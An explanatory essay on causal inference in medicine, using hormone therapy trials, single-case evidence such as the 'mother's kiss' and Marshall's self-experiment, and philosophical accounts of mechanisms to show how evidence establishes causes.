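Researchers can count patients correctly and still get the cause wrong. *Confounding* occurs when two things are correlated wholly or partly because a third influences both. For example, the depth of a wound might influence both whether flies reach it and whether it heals. The best-known medical example concerns hormone replacement therapy, in which women take oestrogen, often with a progestogen, for symptoms of menopause.

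In the 1980s and 1990s, many observational studies, in which researchers record what people do without assigning treatments, found less heart disease among women who took hormones. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* cites a pooled analysis from 1998, which gave a relative risk of 0.70 for oestrogen alone (95% interval 0.65 to 0.75) and 0.66 for the combined treatment (0.53 to 0.84). A relative risk is the risk among users divided by the risk among non-users, so 0.70 means a 30% lower risk of heart disease. The intervals are narrow because the studies included so many women, but these intervals account only for chance.

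The same figure could appear even if the treatment did nothing. Suppose hormones have no effect on the heart, and 2% of well-off women and 4% of poorer women develop heart disease. If 80% of users are well off but only 30% of non-users are, 2.4% of users and 3.4% of non-users will develop it. The relative risk is 0.71, and a study ten times as large would give 0.71 again, with a narrower confidence interval. If researchers have recorded each woman's wealth, they can compare well-off users with well-off non-users, and the difference in heart disease disappears, but they can't do this for a factor they have not recorded.

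There were reasons to suspect confounding here. *Assessing observational studies of medical treatments* reports that women's ideas about youth and femininity greatly influence the choice to take hormones, and may be associated with unmeasured differences in health. In one study, adjusting for socioeconomic status gave results similar to those of randomised trials. Rossouw, in *Debate*, had warned that systematic biases in the observational studies exaggerated the benefits and understated the risks.

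The Women's Health Initiative tested the combined treatment in a randomised trial. *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (Writing Group for the Women's Health Initiative Investigators, 2002) reports on 16,608 mostly healthy women aged 50 to 79, of whom 8,506 took a daily hormone tablet and 8,102 a placebo. The planners had observational evidence of a 40% to 50% reduction in heart disease, but the trial found an increase. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which events occur over time, was 1.29 (1.02 to 1.63), or about seven extra cases per 10,000 women a year. The safety board recommended stopping the trial after an average of 5.2 years because breast cancer had crossed a preset limit and the overall harms exceeded the benefits.

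The trial's evidence that the tablets damage the heart is not very strong, because the interval barely excludes 1 and is not adjusted for the repeated testing of several outcomes during the trial. The trial's evidence against a large average benefit in these women is much stronger, even though it rests on only 286 cases of heart disease.

Observational studies continued to show the same pattern. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of effects of menopausal hormone therapy* covered articles from 2000 to 2019, and its 47 observational studies gave a relative risk of 0.79 for heart attacks (0.75 to 0.84). But the women in its 26 trials were older and had more underlying disease than those in the observational studies, so confounding may not explain all of the disagreement between the two kinds of study.

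### When the treatment began

Many women in the observational studies had already been taking hormones for years when researchers began to follow them. If hormones raise the risk of a heart attack mainly in the first years of use, some of the women harmed would have had their heart attacks before the study began. The remaining users had survived the dangerous period, so they looked unusually healthy. *Point: Incident Exposures, Prevalent Exposures, and Causal Inference* explains the apparent contradiction with the trials this way. Recruiting more long-term users would have repeated this selection error.

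Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008), in *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, tested this kind of explanation on the Nurses' Health Study, one of the largest of the observational studies. They rearranged its records into a series of imitation trials, each comparing women who had just started the combined treatment with eligible women who had not. Epidemiologists call a study that follows people from their first dose a new-user design. The hazard ratio for heart disease was 1.42 in the first two years (0.92 to 2.20) and 0.96 over the whole follow-up (0.78 to 1.18). The large benefit had disappeared, although they had recruited no new nurses.

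The benefit may also depend on how soon after menopause a woman starts. Hernán and colleagues found a hazard ratio of 0.84 for women who started within ten years of menopause and 1.12 for the others. The randomised trial showed a similar pattern. *Advances in hormone replacement therapy* gives its relative risks as 0.89 for women less than ten years past menopause, 1.22 at ten to nineteen years and 1.71 at twenty or more. Two-thirds of the women in the trial were 60 or older when they joined. Hernán and colleagues concluded that time since menopause and length of follow-up could explain most of the disagreement between the nurses' results and the trial's. The evidence on timing is weaker than it may look, since both of Hernán and colleagues' confidence intervals included 1 and their test for a difference between the two groups gave a p-value of 0.08.

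American regulators now give timing much more weight. Eglovitch (2025), in *FDA to remove boxed warnings from hormone therapies for menopause*, reported that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) planned to remove the warnings about heart disease, breast cancer and dementia from the box at the top of the label. Officials cited studies suggesting few risks for women who start before 60 or within ten years of menopause, according to Castanet's *FDA will remove long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs*. In February 2026 the agency approved new labels for six products. It had not asked companies to remove heart disease from the warnings outside the box, according to Shaw Local's *FDA removes menopause hormone therapy warning after 20 years, opening new options* (2026). On 30 October the FDA approved similar labels for three more patches, according to EconoTimes' *FDA Revises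 Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches* (2026).

These changes do not restore the 1990s belief that hormones prevent heart disease. In its February announcement, the FDA listed hot flashes, vaginal dryness and bone loss as approved uses, and claimed that women who start early have lower overall mortality and fewer fractures. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, has gone further and cited figures as evidence that hormones may reduce heart disease. Castanet reports that other experts dispute such claims, including some whose research led to the original warning.

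### What random assignment repairs

In the invented example, the researchers got the wrong answer because wealth influenced which women took hormones. Suppose half of all the women are users, so that 55% of the whole group are well off. If researchers toss a coin for each woman instead of letting her choose, about 55% of each new group will be well off, and about 2.9% of each will develop heart disease. The relative risk is then 1, the correct value. The coin toss also balances diet, temperament and any other traits the women already had, including those nobody thought to record.

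Random assignment never balances the groups perfectly. With 100 women in each group, the share who are well off would typically differ between the groups by about 7 percentage points, and with 8,000 in each, by about 0.8. Random assignment therefore turns confounding from a bias into part of the variance, which shrinks as the groups get larger and is included in the ordinary standard error.

The two groups in the real trial were closely balanced. The average age was 63.2 in the hormone group and 63.3 in the placebo group, and in each group 10.5% smoked and 4.4% were being treated for diabetes. Slightly fewer women in the hormone group had previously had surgery or another procedure to open blocked heart arteries (1.1% against 1.5%, p = 0.04), but with more than two dozen comparisons, chance alone would probably produce a difference like that.

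Random assignment balances the groups only at the start. If women who feel ill stop taking their tablets, comparing those who continued with everyone else reintroduces confounding. The Writing Group therefore compared the women by the group they were assigned to, whether or not they kept taking the tablets. This preserves the balance, but it measures the effect of being assigned hormones, which can differ from the effect of taking them. When Hernán and colleagues adjusted their imitation trials for women who did not keep to their treatment, the hazard ratio for the first two years rose from 1.42 to 1.61. Random assignment does not prevent biased diagnosis either, so the tablets looked alike and the doctors who confirmed each diagnosis did not know which tablets the woman had taken.

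Even a perfect trial does not show how the treatment produces its effect. A hazard ratio of 1.29 could come from blood clots, damage to the arteries or a mixture of harms and benefits. The planners had evidence from cholesterol measurements and animal studies suggesting that hormones were protective, so a plausible account of how hormones work did not reliably predict the result.

The result may also not hold for other people or other treatments. The coin toss assigned hormones only among women who had already joined the trial, and fewer than 17,000 of the more than 373,000 who began screening did so. The women who took hormones all received the same kind of tablet, and *Hormone replacement therapy and cardiovascular risk in postmenopausal women* points out that this limits how far the result applies to newer treatments such as skin patches.

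Random assignment does not fully settle the question of timing. Within each group of women, hormones or placebo were assigned at random, so the comparison between them is fair. But women were not randomly assigned to start five or twenty-five years after menopause, and the later starters differed in other ways, including age.

### Signs that more of the same will not help

When large studies disagree by much more than their standard errors, it is a sign of bias. At the end of March 2021, the Delphi-Facebook and Household Pulse surveys used almost the same question about willingness to have the COVID-19 vaccine, but their estimates for individual states differed by 8.5 percentage points on average, and by as much as 16. At least one of the surveys had to be biased, and more responses would have shrunk their standard errors without removing the bias.

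A result is also less trustworthy if it changes when researchers analyse the same data differently. The nurses' results changed when Hernán and colleagues counted follow-up from the first prescription, so the original result depended heavily on the choice of starting point.

Readers should also be suspicious when a treatment seems to affect something it could not. If women taking hormones had fewer accidents as train passengers, the likely explanation would be some other difference between them and women not taking hormones. Small effects need particular care because a modest bias can create a relative risk of 0.8. Some effects, however, are too large for any plausible confounder to explain.

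The most useful check is to ask how a failure would have entered the count. The surgeon, for example, would never have counted a soldier who died on the road. If the suspected error would make the next thousand cases look the same whether the claim is true or false, those cases have a Bayes factor of 1. Another thousand nurses who had already taken hormones safely for years would have had little heart disease even if the hormones did not protect them.

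## Showing that a cause acted in a single case

A randomised trial can show that a treatment changed what happened to some of the people in it without identifying any of them. The Women's Health Initiative found more heart disease among the women assigned hormones, but nobody could say which of them would have stayed well on the placebo. A woman who had a heart attack while taking the hormones might want to know whether they caused it. The claim that they did is a *single-case causal claim*, meaning that it says a particular cause produced a particular effect in one individual.

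Cartwright (2022), in *How to Learn about Causes in the Single Case*, uses an equation to explain why a trial leaves her question open. For patient i,

outcome(i) = α(i) × treatment(i) + W(i)

If the two groups in a trial are perfectly balanced on everything else that affects the outcome, the difference between their average outcomes equals the treatment's average effect. If that average is above zero, the treatment must have helped at least one patient. But an average benefit of 2 points on a pain scale could mean that the treatment helped every patient by 2 points, or that it helped one in five by 10 points and had no effect on the rest. It could also mean that it helped two in five by 10 points and made another two in five worse by 5.

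To find α for one identified patient, an investigator needs evidence from that patient's own history.

### A sudden change after hours of nothing

In *When are randomised trials unnecessary?*, Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues (2007) use the case of a child with a plastic bead stuck high in one nostril to show that a single patient can provide strong evidence that a treatment worked. A nurse suggested the "mother's kiss", in which the mother holds the other nostril closed and blows into the child's mouth, and the bead came out.

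Their method compares how often the condition changed during treatment with how often it changed before. The kiss takes less than ten seconds. If the bead had been stuck for two hours, it had stayed put for 720 periods of ten seconds. A rate of 0 in 720 would make the ratio infinite, so Glasziou and colleagues count half an event instead of none:

rate ratio = (1/1) ÷ (0.5/720) = 1,440

They also calculate the probability of a coincidence, assuming that the kiss had no effect and the bead was going to come out at some point anyway. If it was equally likely to come out in any of the 720 periods, the chance that it would do so in the one with the kiss is 1 in 720, or about 0.14%.

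The exact figure of 1,440 matters little, because it would have been 2,880 if the child had waited four hours. But only a very large change in the assumptions would make the ratio small. Even if the bead had come loose once by itself during the two hours, the ratio would still be 720. Differences between patients cannot confound the comparison, because it is between the same child's nose at two times. A rival explanation would have to involve something else that happened in those ten seconds.

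Selective reporting is a more serious worry. If 720 mothers tried a useless technique, about one of them would succeed by luck, and hers might be the only published case. Glasziou and colleagues therefore looked for a series of cases, and found one in which the kiss had worked in 15 of 19 children, which luck cannot plausibly explain.

Their second example, a port-wine stain, changes more slowly. This birthmark stays the same after childhood, and laser treatment takes about three months to show an effect. If a stain has not changed for ten years, or 40 periods of three months, and then fades in the three months after treatment, the rate ratio is 1 ÷ (0.5/40) = 80. By the same reasoning as for the bead, the chance of a coincidence is about 1 in 40. A hopeful patient might also imagine the improvement, so Glasziou and colleagues suggest taking a photograph every three months and asking examiners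 who don't know the dates to find the one taken after treatment.

The third example is fundoplication, an operation for heartburn in which surgeons wrap the top of the stomach around the oesophagus to stop acid from rising. In one early series, tests of the oesophagus were abnormal in about 95% of patients before the operation and 5% afterwards. The ratio of the first proportion to the second, calculated from the exact numbers, is about 22 (95% interval 9.8 to 49).

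Glasziou and colleagues propose two conditions for accepting an effect without a randomised trial. The probability of seeing such a difference by chance should be below 1%, and the rate ratio should be above 10. They cite simulations suggesting that a confounder could explain ratios beyond 5 to 10 only if it had implausibly strong links to both the treatment and the outcome. The hormone studies fell far short of the second condition, since a relative risk of 0.70 is a ratio of only 1.4 when inverted. A single port-wine stain would fail the first condition, because the probability of seeing the difference by chance is 2.5%, so the case for lasers also relies on what doctors know about other stains. Glasziou and colleagues call the threshold a matter of judgement.

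Some doctors accept much smaller effects as grounds for more confidence. Under GRADE, a widely used system for rating medical evidence, reviewers consider raising the rating of a rigorous observational study by one level for a twofold effect and by two levels for a fivefold one, according to *Common misunderstandings of evidence-based medicine*. But Nagendran, Pereira and colleagues concluded in *Very large treatment effects in randomised trials as an empirical marker* that a fivefold effect in one trial, even a randomised one, is not a reliable sign that further trials are unnecessary. One of them, Peter McCulloch, had also worked on the 2007 paper. Their finding is a weaker objection to the bead example, because a small trial can produce a large ratio from a few chance events, while the bead's ratio comes from two hours in which nothing happened.

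The method fails when a condition comes and goes. Suppose a woman's eczema clears up by itself in half of all months. If it clears in the month after she starts a new cream, the rate ratio is only 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2, and a useless cream would appear to work half the time. She probably started the cream in a bad month, when her skin was likely to get better anyway. A drug to prevent strokes is even harder to judge from one patient, because someone whose stroke it prevented looks the same as someone who was never going to have one.

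### Reactions that one report can prove

Some effects can be traced to their cause even without a steady background. Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, argue that for four kinds of drug side effect, a single report needs no larger study to confirm it. Doctors usually treat single reports of side effects as weak evidence that does need such a study.

In the first kind, the drug forms part of the damage. Triamterene, a drug that makes the kidneys excrete more salt and water, can crystallise when the urine contains too much of it to stay dissolved. If a patient passes a kidney stone and a laboratory finds that it consists entirely or mostly of triamterene, the drug must have caused the stone or at least had a major part in it. The patient's diet or family history might have made a stone more likely, but a triamterene stone cannot form without the drug.

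Aronson and Hauben warn that a trace of triamterene in a stone is much weaker evidence. The patient may already have been forming ordinary stones, and some triamterene may have crystallised along with the other material. In that case the patient would probably have had the stone without the drug. The amount of triamterene therefore matters more than its presence, which shows only that the patient took the drug.

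The second kind of reaction has a location or pattern that points to the drug. A cancer drug that leaks from a vein damages the tissue around the needle, and an aspirin held in the mouth can leave an ulcer where it lay. Such a location rules out causes that would act elsewhere in the body, but it may not show whether the drug or something given with it caused the damage. In Nicolau's syndrome, patches of skin die after an injection into a muscle. The injection is clearly responsible, but researchers have not established how much of the damage comes from the needle, the volume of fluid or the drug's physical properties. Some reactions at injection sites may be allergies to latex in the drug's packaging.

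For the third kind, a doctor can reproduce the reaction in a test. Some drugs make the skin sensitive to light. In a photopatch test, the doctor puts the drug on some areas of skin and the same preparation without the drug on others, then shines ultraviolet light on some of each. If the skin reacts only where it had both the drug and the light, neither the light alone nor the rest of the preparation can explain the reaction. A negative result is less informative, because the test sometimes misses real reactions.

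The fourth kind is infection from a product that contains live microbes or has become contaminated. Doctors put a weakened bacterium called BCG into the bladder to treat cancer, and it occasionally causes a serious infection. The patient could have caught the infection elsewhere, so the laboratory has to show that the organism in the patient matches the one in the product. For mumps vaccine, a genetic test can distinguish a vaccine strain from the wild virus.

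A report that contains enough evidence to prove its claim is valuable because nobody else may ever check the claim. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* covered 56 newly suspected reactions to 24 drugs. Other articles had cited the original studies a median of seven times, but none had evaluated any of the reactions in detail.

### Stopping, restarting and tossing a coin

Most side effects leave no such trace, and a headache feels much the same whatever caused it. The doctor can still stop the drug and see whether the headaches stop, then give it again and see whether they return. Suppose a patient has headaches on one day in ten anyway, at random. Even if the drug is harmless, she has a 10% chance of a headache on the day she restarts it, but only a 0.1% chance of having one on each of three restarts.

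Repetition makes coincidence unlikely, but it does not rule out expectation, since a patient who believes that a drug gives her headaches may get one because she expects it. Aronson and Hauben note that a restart is better evidence if the patient does not know about it, or if the doctor compares the drug with a placebo. Doctors should not try to reproduce many reactions at all, so the Naranjo scale, a common checklist for suspected reactions, also gives points for other evidence. *Polymyalgia Rheumatica (PMR) and Polymyalgia Rheumatica-like (PMR-like) Manifestations in Cancer Patients* applies the scale to reports of pain and stiffness after immunotherapy. One patient's case scored 2 points because the symptoms began after the drug, 1 because they improved after it was stopped, and 2 because the doctors had excluded other causes. Earlier reports and objective test results added 1 point each.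 Nobody had restarted the drug or tried a placebo, so the total was 7, which the scale classes as "probable", 2 points short of "definite".

A randomised trial within one patient stops and restarts a treatment in random order, alternating it with a placebo. Suppose a woman with chronic pain takes a drug for one week of each pair of weeks and a placebo for the other. A coin toss determines the order in each pair, and neither she nor her doctor knows the order until the trial ends. She rates her pain from 0 to 10.

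| Pair of weeks | Pain on the drug | Pain on the placebo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 5 | 4 | 7 |

Her pain averages 4.4 on the drug and 6.4 on the placebo. If the drug does nothing, she would have had the same ten scores however the coin landed, and only the labels would have changed. Five tosses have 32 equally likely outcomes. Only one puts the drug in the better week of every pair, so the chance of this result with a useless drug is 1 in 32, or about 3%. Two more pairs with the same result would lower it to 1 in 128, below the 1% that Glasziou and colleagues ask for.

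Tossing a coin each week to choose between the drug and a placebo makes it possible to study a condition that fluctuates, because good and bad weeks are equally likely to be assigned to the drug. The condition must still be long-lasting, and the drug must act and wear off quickly. If the drug's effect lasted into a placebo week, some of that effect would be attributed to the placebo.

A patient's condition may also vary too much for a few trial periods to show whether a drug worked in that patient. *Aggregated N-of-1 trials for unlicensed medicines for small populations* describes how two Dutch bodies assessed a set of single-patient trials of ephedrine for myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. Ephedrine lowered the severity score by an average of 1 point, while the planners had assumed 3.5 when they calculated how much data they needed. The Medicines Evaluation Board called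 the scores within each patient "highly variable", saw no clear and consistent effect in any one patient, and noted that individuals could not be classed as responders. The trials therefore produced an average effect without showing which patients the drug had helped.

### Tracing a cause through its steps

People often establish what caused a single event without repeating it. Investigators concluded that a failed seal had destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, although they had no second launch that was identical except for the seal. Cartwright drew on engineering, applied science and policy evaluation to collect the kinds of evidence that people use in such cases. She illustrates them with an invented example in which she swallows a deadly poison, takes an emetic (a drug that causes vomiting) and survives.

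| Kind of evidence | In the poisoning | What it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination of alternatives | Few people survive this poison, and she had taken no antidote and built up no tolerance | She survived for some other reason |
| Supporting factors | She took the emetic before her stomach had absorbed too much poison | The emetic came too late |
| Intermediate step | She vomited | The emetic had no effect on her |
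| Side effects of the cause at work | The vomit contained a lot of poison | The vomiting brought up only food |
| Character of the effect | Her remaining symptoms matched the amount of poison left in her, and came at the right time | She had never swallowed a dangerous dose |

Cartwright calls the elimination of alternatives indirect evidence because it concerns other possible causes rather than the emetic itself. It is also the only kind of evidence that can show by itself that the emetic saved her, since if nothing else could have done so, the emetic must have. But it is hard to know that the list of alternatives is complete.

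The other four kinds are direct evidence, and each leaves gaps that another may fill, so Cartwright recommends collecting as many kinds as possible. For example, poisons can also cause vomiting, so she might have vomited without the emetic. That is less likely if the vomiting began a few minutes after she took the emetic and hours after she took the poison.

*Single Case Causes* (Cartwright, 2015) offers a theory of why these facts count as evidence. A cause seldom works alone. A struck match lights only if there is oxygen, and the two together are enough for a flame, though a lighter would also have produced one. On Cartwright's account, the emetic saved the patient if she took it, she survived, and the emetic was enough to save her in combination with other factors that were actually present. An investigator can write an equation like the one at the start of this section for each step,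 from emetic to vomiting to less poison to survival. Each item in the catalogue helps fill in one of these equations.

An emetic can save a poisoned woman even if she would have survived without it. Suppose a nurse had been ready to pump her stomach if the emetic failed. The emetic still saved her, so "the emetic saved her" doesn't simply mean "without the emetic, she would have died", as is commonly thought. An investigator could show that the emetic saved her by following the steps and finding the poison in the vomit and the pump unused. Asking only what would have happened without the emetic would give the wrong answer.

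The catalogue has no rule for adding up the evidence. Cartwright replies that every method needs judgement, since nobody can calculate how far a real trial met its assumptions. That is true, but a trial gives a figure for the role of chance if its assumptions hold, and the catalogue does not. The catalogue also depends heavily on knowledge from other cases. For example, the claim that few people survive the poison comes from counting people who swallowed it.

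### What Barry Marshall's infection showed

In the early 1980s, the Australian doctors Robin Warren and Barry Marshall thought a spiral bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, inflamed the stomach and probably caused ulcers. They had a strong correlation. *Pyloric Campylobacter infection and gastroduodenal disease* (1985), which uses an early name for the bacterium, reports that doctors at Fremantle Hospital isolated it from 114 of 267 patients whose stomachs they biopsied. In 1984 they did not grow it from any patient whose stomach lining looked normal under the microscope.

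But the bacterium may simply have grown well in stomachs that were already inflamed. More biopsies of the same kind would have shown the same pattern whether the bacterium caused the inflammation or followed it. Warren and Marshall wrote in 1984 that "cause-and-effect cannot be proved in a study of this kind" (quoted in Famous Scientists' *Barry Marshall*).

In late July 1984, Marshall drank beef broth containing about a billion of the bacteria, according to The Biomedical Scientist's *Acute gastritis and the Nobel prize*. *Attempt to fulfil Koch's postulates for pyloric Campylobacter* (1985) reports that the "volunteer" had a normal stomach lining beforehand and then a mild illness lasting fourteen days. A biopsy on the tenth day showed gastritis (inflammation of the stomach lining), which had largely gone by the fourteenth day. In *Helicobacter pylori* (2014), Marshall recalls that he wrote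 the paper in the third person because he was embarrassed that it was a self-experiment.

The experiment was an intervention on one person, with a biopsy before and after. The bacteria arrived in a healthy stomach and the inflammation followed, which addressed the suspicion that inflammation had let the bacteria in. The experiment had no placebo, and other causes of a short stomach illness remained possible. Some outside support came from a mysterious stomach illness that had been spreading among volunteers in laboratories that measured acid secretion. An editorial in *The Lancet* agreed with Marshall that the same bacterium, carried on contaminated equipment, would explain it.

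Marshall did not develop an ulcer. The 1985 paper only proposed that the infection might become chronic and make ulcers more likely. Popular accounts often claim more. Discover's *The Doctor Who Drank Infectious Broth, Gave Himself an Ulcer* describes gastritis, despite its title, but claims that his biopsy proved that bacteria were the cause of ulcers. *Self-censorship*, a paper on whether journals should publish self-experiments, also credits him with demonstrating the bacterium's role in ulcers by drinking it.

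The missing ulcer is also almost no evidence that the bacterium is harmless. *Reconceptualizing peptic ulcers as a psychosomatic disorder*, which proposes that ulcers have a psychological origin, argues that gastritis without an ulcer is inconsistent with the bacterium being their primary cause. But a cause can be the main source of a disease without producing it in everyone. Suppose the bacterium causes ulcers in one infected person in ten. If one person drinks it and gets no ulcer, the Bayes factor is 0.9, which lowers the odds that the bacterium causes ulcers by only a tenth. Two weeks of illness without an ulcer is even weaker evidence than a lifetime of infection without one.

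To find out whether the bacterium mattered for ulcers, doctors had to remove it from people who had them and see whether the ulcers stayed away. In 1988 Marshall, Warren and colleagues published a double-blind trial of patients with duodenal ulcers, which form just beyond the stomach. Ulcers came back much less often in the patients whose infection had gone. In 1990 Erik Rauws and Guido Tytgat reported cures of duodenal ulcers after eradicating the bacterium. Marshall recalls that journals had not allowed the word "cure" in articles about duodenal ulcers until then, and that leading American journals took almost a decade after his 1985 paper to accept the hypothesis as proven.

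### How often the cause acts

A single case can show that a cause is able to produce an effect, but finding out how often it does requires counting cases. A stone made of triamterene proves that the drug can form stones, but Aronson and Hauben add that only further studies can measure the risk. *Managing dangerous liaisons* attributes roughly 80% of stomach cancers to infection with *Helicobacter pylori*. About half the people in the world carry the bacterium, according to the same review, but only around 1% to 3% of them develop stomach cancer.

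Even when a treatment has had a large effect in every patient so far, how often it works can remain uncertain. *A novel trial methodology to test interventions with very large effect sizes* discusses the cancer drug dostarlimab. All signs of a certain type of rectal cancer disappeared in each of the first 12 patients who received it. Tumours like these hardly ever vanish by themselves, so the drug can almost certainly remove them. But by the calculation behind the rule of three, 12 successes in 12 patients are compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%, which a patient needs to know when deciding whether to go without surgery.

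Estimates of how often the mother's kiss works can vary without weakening the claim that it worked in a single case. In 1891 Dr T. J. Slaton of Kentucky described almost the same technique, with a thin cloth over the child's mouth. *A Simple Pneumatic Method of Removing Foreign Substances from the Nasal Cavity* reports his claim that it worked nine times out of ten, with one failure in ten years. In the series that Glasziou and colleagues found, the technique worked in 15 of 19 children (79%). No one could have predicted either figure from the rate ratio of 1,440, because that ratio describes what happened to one bead and would be just as high if the technique failed in most other children.

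In *Efficacy and safety of the "mother's kiss" technique*, Cook, Burton and Glasziou (2012) later combined six series and found 91 successes in 152 children, or 60% (95% interval 52% to 67%). That is about two standard errors below the earlier 79%. They also found two reports of single cases, both successes, as one would expect when few doctors write up failures. They accept such reports as enough to show that the technique sometimes works, because an object in the nose will not usually move by itself.

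Even the 60% may not apply to the next child. The largest series had 41 successes in 84 children, or 49%, while a series of eight had no failures. Series that followed children from the start had a success rate of 70%, and those that relied on old records had 54%. The lower rate in the old records is surprising, because a doctor who removed a bead with forceps might not have recorded that the kiss had failed first, and such omissions should have raised the apparent success rate.

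Some failures probably happened because what Cartwright calls a supporting factor was missing. Two of the series reported that an object is more likely to fly out if it blocks the nostril completely, since air can escape around one that doesn't. But among the objects that Cook and colleagues could compare by shape, the kiss removed 73% of the smooth, regular ones and 77% of the irregular ones. Shape may be a poor guide to whether air can get past, and none of the series gave enough detail to test whether the failures depended instead on where the object was or how long it had been there.

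## Establishing the mechanism behind a correlation

The mother's kiss probably removes a bead from a child's nose because the mother's breath passes through the child's mouth to the back of the nose, where the pressure pushes the bead out. This explanation is plausible because air could push a bead out this way and nothing known about noses rules it out. But a plausible mechanism can be wrong, and a real one may act in too few patients to explain the result. To establish a mechanism, an investigator has to show that its parts did produce the effect in the cases studied, often and strongly enough to account for the size of the effect.

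### Parts, activities and organisation

*Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes". For example, when one nerve cell signals to another, it releases molecules that drift across a narrow gap, bind to receptors on the second cell and change its voltage. The cells, molecules and receptors are entities, and releasing, drifting and binding are activities. Organisation matters because the cells have to be close together and the steps have to happen in the right order.

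In a diagram of a mechanism that runs from A to B to C, each arrow stands for an activity. If someone can name A and B but can't explain what A does to B, their explanation has a gap. Machamer and colleagues call a description with such gaps a sketch. They also distinguish between showing how something could work, how it plausibly works and how it actually works.

Their main example is the discovery of how cells build proteins, which are chains of amino acids in a particular order. In 1954 the physicist George Gamow proposed that amino acids line up by fitting into holes in DNA. James Watson knew that proteins form in association with RNA, a related molecule, so he proposed that the holes were in RNA instead, with different shapes for different amino acids. He had named parts and an activity that could put amino acids in order, and his proposal agreed with the evidence at the time. Biologists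 then found that the RNA in ribosomes, where most of a cell's RNA is, was very similar across species whose DNA was very different. Holes that hardly varied could not produce such different proteins. The order comes from another kind of RNA, which copies the DNA and pairs with small carrier molecules that each bring one amino acid.

It took a measurement of the RNA to expose Watson's mistake. More examples of proteins with their amino acids in order would not have exposed it, because he had designed the holes to explain that order.

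According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, philosophers have mostly stopped looking for necessary and sufficient conditions for being a mechanism. A chimney, for example, is hard to classify because it draws out smoke through the arrangement of its bricks, although the bricks don't do anything. For someone judging evidence, the definition matters less than whether each part and each causal link in a proposed mechanism has its own support.

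### Changing the parts and the whole

The philosopher James Woodward's 2003 account of causation gives a test for a single causal link. X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y or its probability. The intervention must affect Y only through X, and it must not be correlated with other causes of Y. A researcher who wants to know whether molecules released by one nerve cell carry its signal to a second can block the second cell's receptors and see whether it still responds. If the blocking drug also poisons the second cell, the test is invalid, because the poisoning alone could stop the response.

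Even if tests confirm each causal link in a proposed mechanism separately, the first cause may have little effect on the final outcome. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by one point, and lowering it by twenty points prevents many strokes. Both links are real, but the drug may prevent hardly any strokes. A researcher can learn more by giving the drug while holding blood pressure fixed. If the drug still prevents just as many strokes, its effect does not depend on lowering blood pressure.

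In 2007, Carl Craver proposed a test for whether a part belongs to a mechanism. It belongs if changing what the part does changes what the whole does, and vice versa. A heart valve meets both conditions, because damaging it impairs the pumping of blood, and making the heart pump faster through exercise makes the valve open and close more often. The sound of the heartbeat meets only the second condition, because it speeds up with exercise but muffling it would not affect the pumping.

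A part can fail Craver's test and still belong to the mechanism, because another part may take over when a researcher removes it. A healthy person who donates a kidney still filters blood well enough, although the donated kidney had been doing about half the filtering. Critics have also pointed out that changing the whole is not an intervention in Woodward's strict sense. A heart cannot pump faster while its parts carry on as before, so climbing the stairs changes the whole and the parts together. The climb shows that the valve's activity changes along with the pumping, but evidence that the valve contributes to the pumping has to come mainly from damaging the valve.

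### Whether a causal claim needs a mechanism

Researchers rarely have this kind of evidence when a correlation first appears, so they need to know whether they can call it causal without establishing a mechanism. In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that in medicine they normally cannot. *Establishing causal claims in medicine* (Williamson 2019) restates their view, now known as the Russo-Williamson thesis, that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally requires establishing both that the cause and effect are correlated after allowing for possible confounders and that some mechanism accounts for the correlation. Williamson counts a claim as established once people can use it as evidence for other claims, confident that further research will not overturn it.

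The thesis conflicts with common practice. *Mechanisms and the Evidence Hierarchy* (Clarke, Gillies and colleagues, 2013) points out that the Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine puts "mechanism-based reasoning" on the lowest of its five levels of evidence and randomised trials near the top.

The argument for the thesis starts from the many ways a correlation can arise without causation. Besides chance, selection and confounding, there are stranger ones. British bread prices are correlated with the sea level in Venice because both have been rising for separate reasons. Cases of "consumption" are correlated with cases of "scrofula" because both words refer to tuberculosis. If A does cause B, it must do so through some mechanism that can explain the correlation. So, the argument goes, establishing that A causes B also requires establishing that such a mechanism exists.

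The thesis requires evidence that a mechanism exists, but not knowledge of its details, which makes it much easier to satisfy than it sounds. Williamson accepts that several large, well-run trials with a consistent and sizeable effect can rule out every other explanation of a correlation, and so establish that there is some mechanism, though he adds that trials are rarely good enough to do this alone. Jeremy Howick, a philosopher of medicine, had offered aspirin and general anaesthesia as counterexamples, because doctors accepted both without knowing how they worked. Williamson considers both cases compatible with the thesis.

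His best example of a mechanism helping to establish a cause is aristolochic acid, which occurs in some Chinese herbs. In 2002 the International Agency for Research on Cancer had evidence that the herbs caused cancer, but only limited human evidence that the acid itself did. By its next review it had few new human studies but much stronger evidence about how the acid acts, and it accepted that the acid causes cancer.

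ECMO is a treatment that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Early studies without randomisation suggested that it raised survival from about 20% to about 80% in newborn babies whose lungs were too immature to supply enough oxygen. Researchers still ran at least five randomised trials, and babies in the control groups died. The early studies showed about a fourfold fall in deaths, which is below the tenfold ratio that Glasziou and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb for effects that bias is unlikely to explain. But a smaller effect can still be real, and other evidence can support it. Williamson argues that the trials were unnecessary because doctors already understood the mechanism in detail. His argument is strong, but it depends on the earlier babies having been about as ill as those given ECMO.

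Knowledge of mechanisms can also count against a trial's findings. In 2001 Leonard Leibovici reported a randomised trial of prayer for patients with bloodstream infections. The patients had been in hospital between 1990 and 1996, but the prayer took place in 2000. The group that was prayed for had shorter fevers and hospital stays. Nobody should conclude that the prayer worked, and Williamson's explanation is that well-tested science rules out a mechanism that acts backwards in time.

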